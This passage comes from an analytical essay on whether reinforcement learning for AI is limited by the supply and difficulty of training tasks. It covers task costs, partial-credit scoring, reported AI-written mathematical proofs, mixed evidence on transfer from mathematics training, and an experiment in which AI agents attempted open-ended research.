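At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, the whole set would cost between $340,000 and $3.4 million. A large AI company could buy many such sets and could reuse the tasks or generate variants before paying for more.

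The scoring method also made more of the tasks useful. Each task had many separate checks, and the reward was the share that a rollout passed, or zero if the rollout broke something that had worked before. A rollout that passed three of 12 checks earned 0.25, so the model could learn from a task that it never completed. Partial credit recovers much of the signal that hard tasks often fail to give under pass-or-fail marking, but it works only where a program can check parts of a task separately, which is usually not possible for a mathematics problem with a single numerical answer.

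AI may also take over more of the work of making tasks. In 2025 Greenblatt thought it would be perhaps three years before AI could build high-quality environments mostly by itself, and that it would gradually help more until then. Xiaomi's agents already do part of this work by turning features of existing software into new tasks.

### Problems that had no answer to learn from

The most striking evidence against a ceiling comes from mathematics. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s and is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. According to the computer scientist Scott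 Aaronson, both proofs came with versions that Lean can verify.

The same month, a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. Mollick writes that betting markets had expected a proof in 2035, and that one leading mathematician had not expected one before 2050.

Nobody knew how to solve these problems, so no training set could have contained the answers. Models that could only match the people who write their training problems would not have found these proofs. Human mathematicians also learn from exercises with known answers before they prove anything new, so it is not surprising in principle that a model can do the same. The results are strong evidence that the difficulty of human-written problems doesn't set a ceiling on what AI can do in mathematics.

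The results are much weaker evidence about the supply of training problems, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has disclosed what its model trained on. Ordinary competition and textbook problems may have been enough. Or the companies may have used large private collections of problems that experts wrote or models generated, in which case the results show that a rich company can overcome a shortage, not that there was none.

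The models may even have trained on unsolved problems. *The Two-Hump Problem* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on the Andrews-Curtis conjecture, which has been open for more than 60 years. The conjecture is that certain descriptions of the simplest possible group can always be simplified using a few permitted kinds of move. Solving one case may take hundreds of moves in the right order, but a program can easily check whether they work. Open questions can therefore supply training problems without an answer key, just as they supply test questions for Epoch AI.

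The proofs also don't show how reliable the models are. If a company's model solved five of 1,000 open problems, the company could announce those five, and outsiders might never hear about the 995 failures. Such a model would still have gone beyond human-written answers, but it might be a poor tool for any particular problem. The human contribution to the Riemann proof may also have been important.

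Even full details of the training would not settle what happens by 2028, because a company could have produced these results with a stock of hard problems that will be too easy for its next model. But anyone predicting a ceiling in mathematics must now explain why it would begin just after a year of such fast progress.

### Does practice in mathematics help with other work?

Mathematics is unusually easy to check, so the wider argument depends on transfer, meaning improvement on one kind of task after training on another. If transfer were strong, a company could improve its model at everything by training mostly on mathematics problems. Otherwise, it needs suitable tasks for each kind of work.

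Tan and colleagues found that training on mathematics alone transferred little to other subjects. The Qwen2.5 models they tested improved on other mathematics tests, from primary-school questions to AIME, but their scores barely changed on 164 programming exercises and 200 science questions. Some of the larger models got worse on 200 logic puzzles.

Later results are mixed. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) each trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 mathematics problems. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports figures from another experiment. The table shows how scores outside mathematics changed.

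| Study | Programming | Science | Logic and puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Almost none | Almost none | Worse for some larger models |
| Yang and colleagues | Not tested | +9.0 points | +9.0 points on logic, +3.8 on puzzles |
| Yin and colleagues | +24.4 and +17.0 points on two tests | No change | Not tested |
| *From Pixels to Digital Agents* | −3.23% | Not given | +13.35% |

The model's nine-point gain in science, from 10.7% to 19.6% on GPQA, still left it below the 25% that guessing would give. It probably often failed to give an answer in the required form, and training partly fixed that. When Yin and colleagues tested the same starting model on the hardest part of GPQA, it scored 43.4% both before and after training on mathematics.

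Training on the subject itself worked much better. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, training on science questions raised the GPQA score by 27.3 points, and training on logic problems raised the logic score by 76.6. Adding mathematics after science lowered the science score by 12.9 points compared with training on science alone, whereas adding it before science raised the score by 2.5 points.

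The large gains in programming are harder to dismiss, but they may have little to do with the mathematics. Yin and colleagues also trained the model on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, using a learned judge that never saw a reference answer. This raised the score on the first programming test by 23.8 points, almost as much as mathematics did. The model scored 79.2% on MATH-500 after chat training and 79.8% after mathematics training. Yang and colleagues similarly found that logic problems raised the MATH-500 score by 24.2 points, compared with 25.7 for mathematics problems.

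Many kinds of practice seem to draw out skills that a small, lightly trained model already has. The gains are real, and Yin and colleagues found that most of the improvement on MATH-500 came from fewer reasoning errors, with little from better formatting. But a leading model has already had a lot of reinforcement learning, so it probably has fewer skills left to draw out.

Two other papers report modest benefits. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that models trained on mathematics kept or slightly improved their scores in general reasoning and programming. In *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026), mathematics accounted for most of the gain on seven general reasoning tests, and adding games increased it further. The paper's best method, which combined mathematics and games, also did well on simulated household chores and online shopping.

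Practice on longer, more realistic tasks may transfer better. After training by Mehta and colleagues, the model completed five of the 20 multi-hour projects in SWE-Marathon, up from one, although none of the training tasks resembled them. That is too few to prove much alone, but the improvement across all the tests was statistically significant. Before training, the model had often come close to succeeding, and its median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the checks for the new feature. The model seems to have learned to finish work carefully, for example by testing every requirement, which is useful on many kinds of tasks. Mehta and colleagues also cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%.

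The founders of Mechanize were more pessimistic about the methods of mid-2025. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that abilities from training on narrow tasks "generalize poorly". They compared this with language models before GPT-3, which needed separate training for each use. Much broader training later made that unnecessary. Mechanize would gain if AI developers decided they needed many more kinds of task.

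If training on one kind of work does little to improve performance on others, progress would cost more but would not necessarily stop. As a rough illustration, if there were 1,000 kinds of work and each needed its own 1,700 tasks, developers would need 1.7 million tasks. At $1,000 each, these would cost $1.7 billion, or about 9% of the $19 billion OpenAI is projected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Organizing enough experts could take years, and each new model might need harder tasks. The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how to write a reliable verifier for some of this work.

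### Work that no program can check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks" in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but doubt whether success on tasks with clear answers will carry over to long, messy work such as research.

Their main evidence is an experiment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). AI agents received the central questions of two good but unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors judged the agents' papers and clearly rejected both.

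The agents had some promising ideas but dropped them quickly, often after testing them on poor data. When their own AI reviewers criticized the work, they added caveats instead of trying another approach, and each left more than half of its budget for model use unspent. These look like failures of judgment, and good judgment would be hard to reward with an automated grader.

Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's essay on the experiment, acknowledges these problems and the team leaders' known scepticism about explosive AI progress. The paper appeared in July 2026, before several of the year's strongest models were released, so the result may already be out of date.

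Yin and colleagues provide more controlled evidence, though for chat rather than research. On a test of open-ended requests, the small Qwen model won 26.5% of comparisons with an older version of GPT-4 before training. This rose to 64.2% after training on mathematics with a verifier, and to 79.4% after training on chat requests with a learned judge. Another model, trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many fields, reached only 65.0%, so having 46 times as many checkable problems as the mathematics run did almost nothing to close the gap with chat training. An AI model also decided the winners on the test, so some of chat training's advantage may come from the training and test judges scoring similar kinds of answers highly.

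Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that AI needs a different kind of data. They think AI's abilities are uneven because some mental functions, such as judging one's own knowledge or changing one's approach, are hard to infer from people's behaviour. They suggest that large sets of brain data might help teach these functions, but such datasets don't exist yet. This is a research proposal, and recent progress on long software tasks shows that ordinary training can still improve some related habits, such as checking one's own work.

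How much the gap matters depends on how much of a job falls on each side of it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI can speed up, and k is how many times faster it does that share. If AI does half of a research project 100 times faster (s = 0.5, k = 100), the project goes about twice as fast. If it does 90% of the project 100 times faster (s = 0.9, k = 100), the project goes about nine times as fast, which would hardly feel like a ceiling. The essay concludes that progress could remain slow overall if many bottlenecks prove hard to remove.
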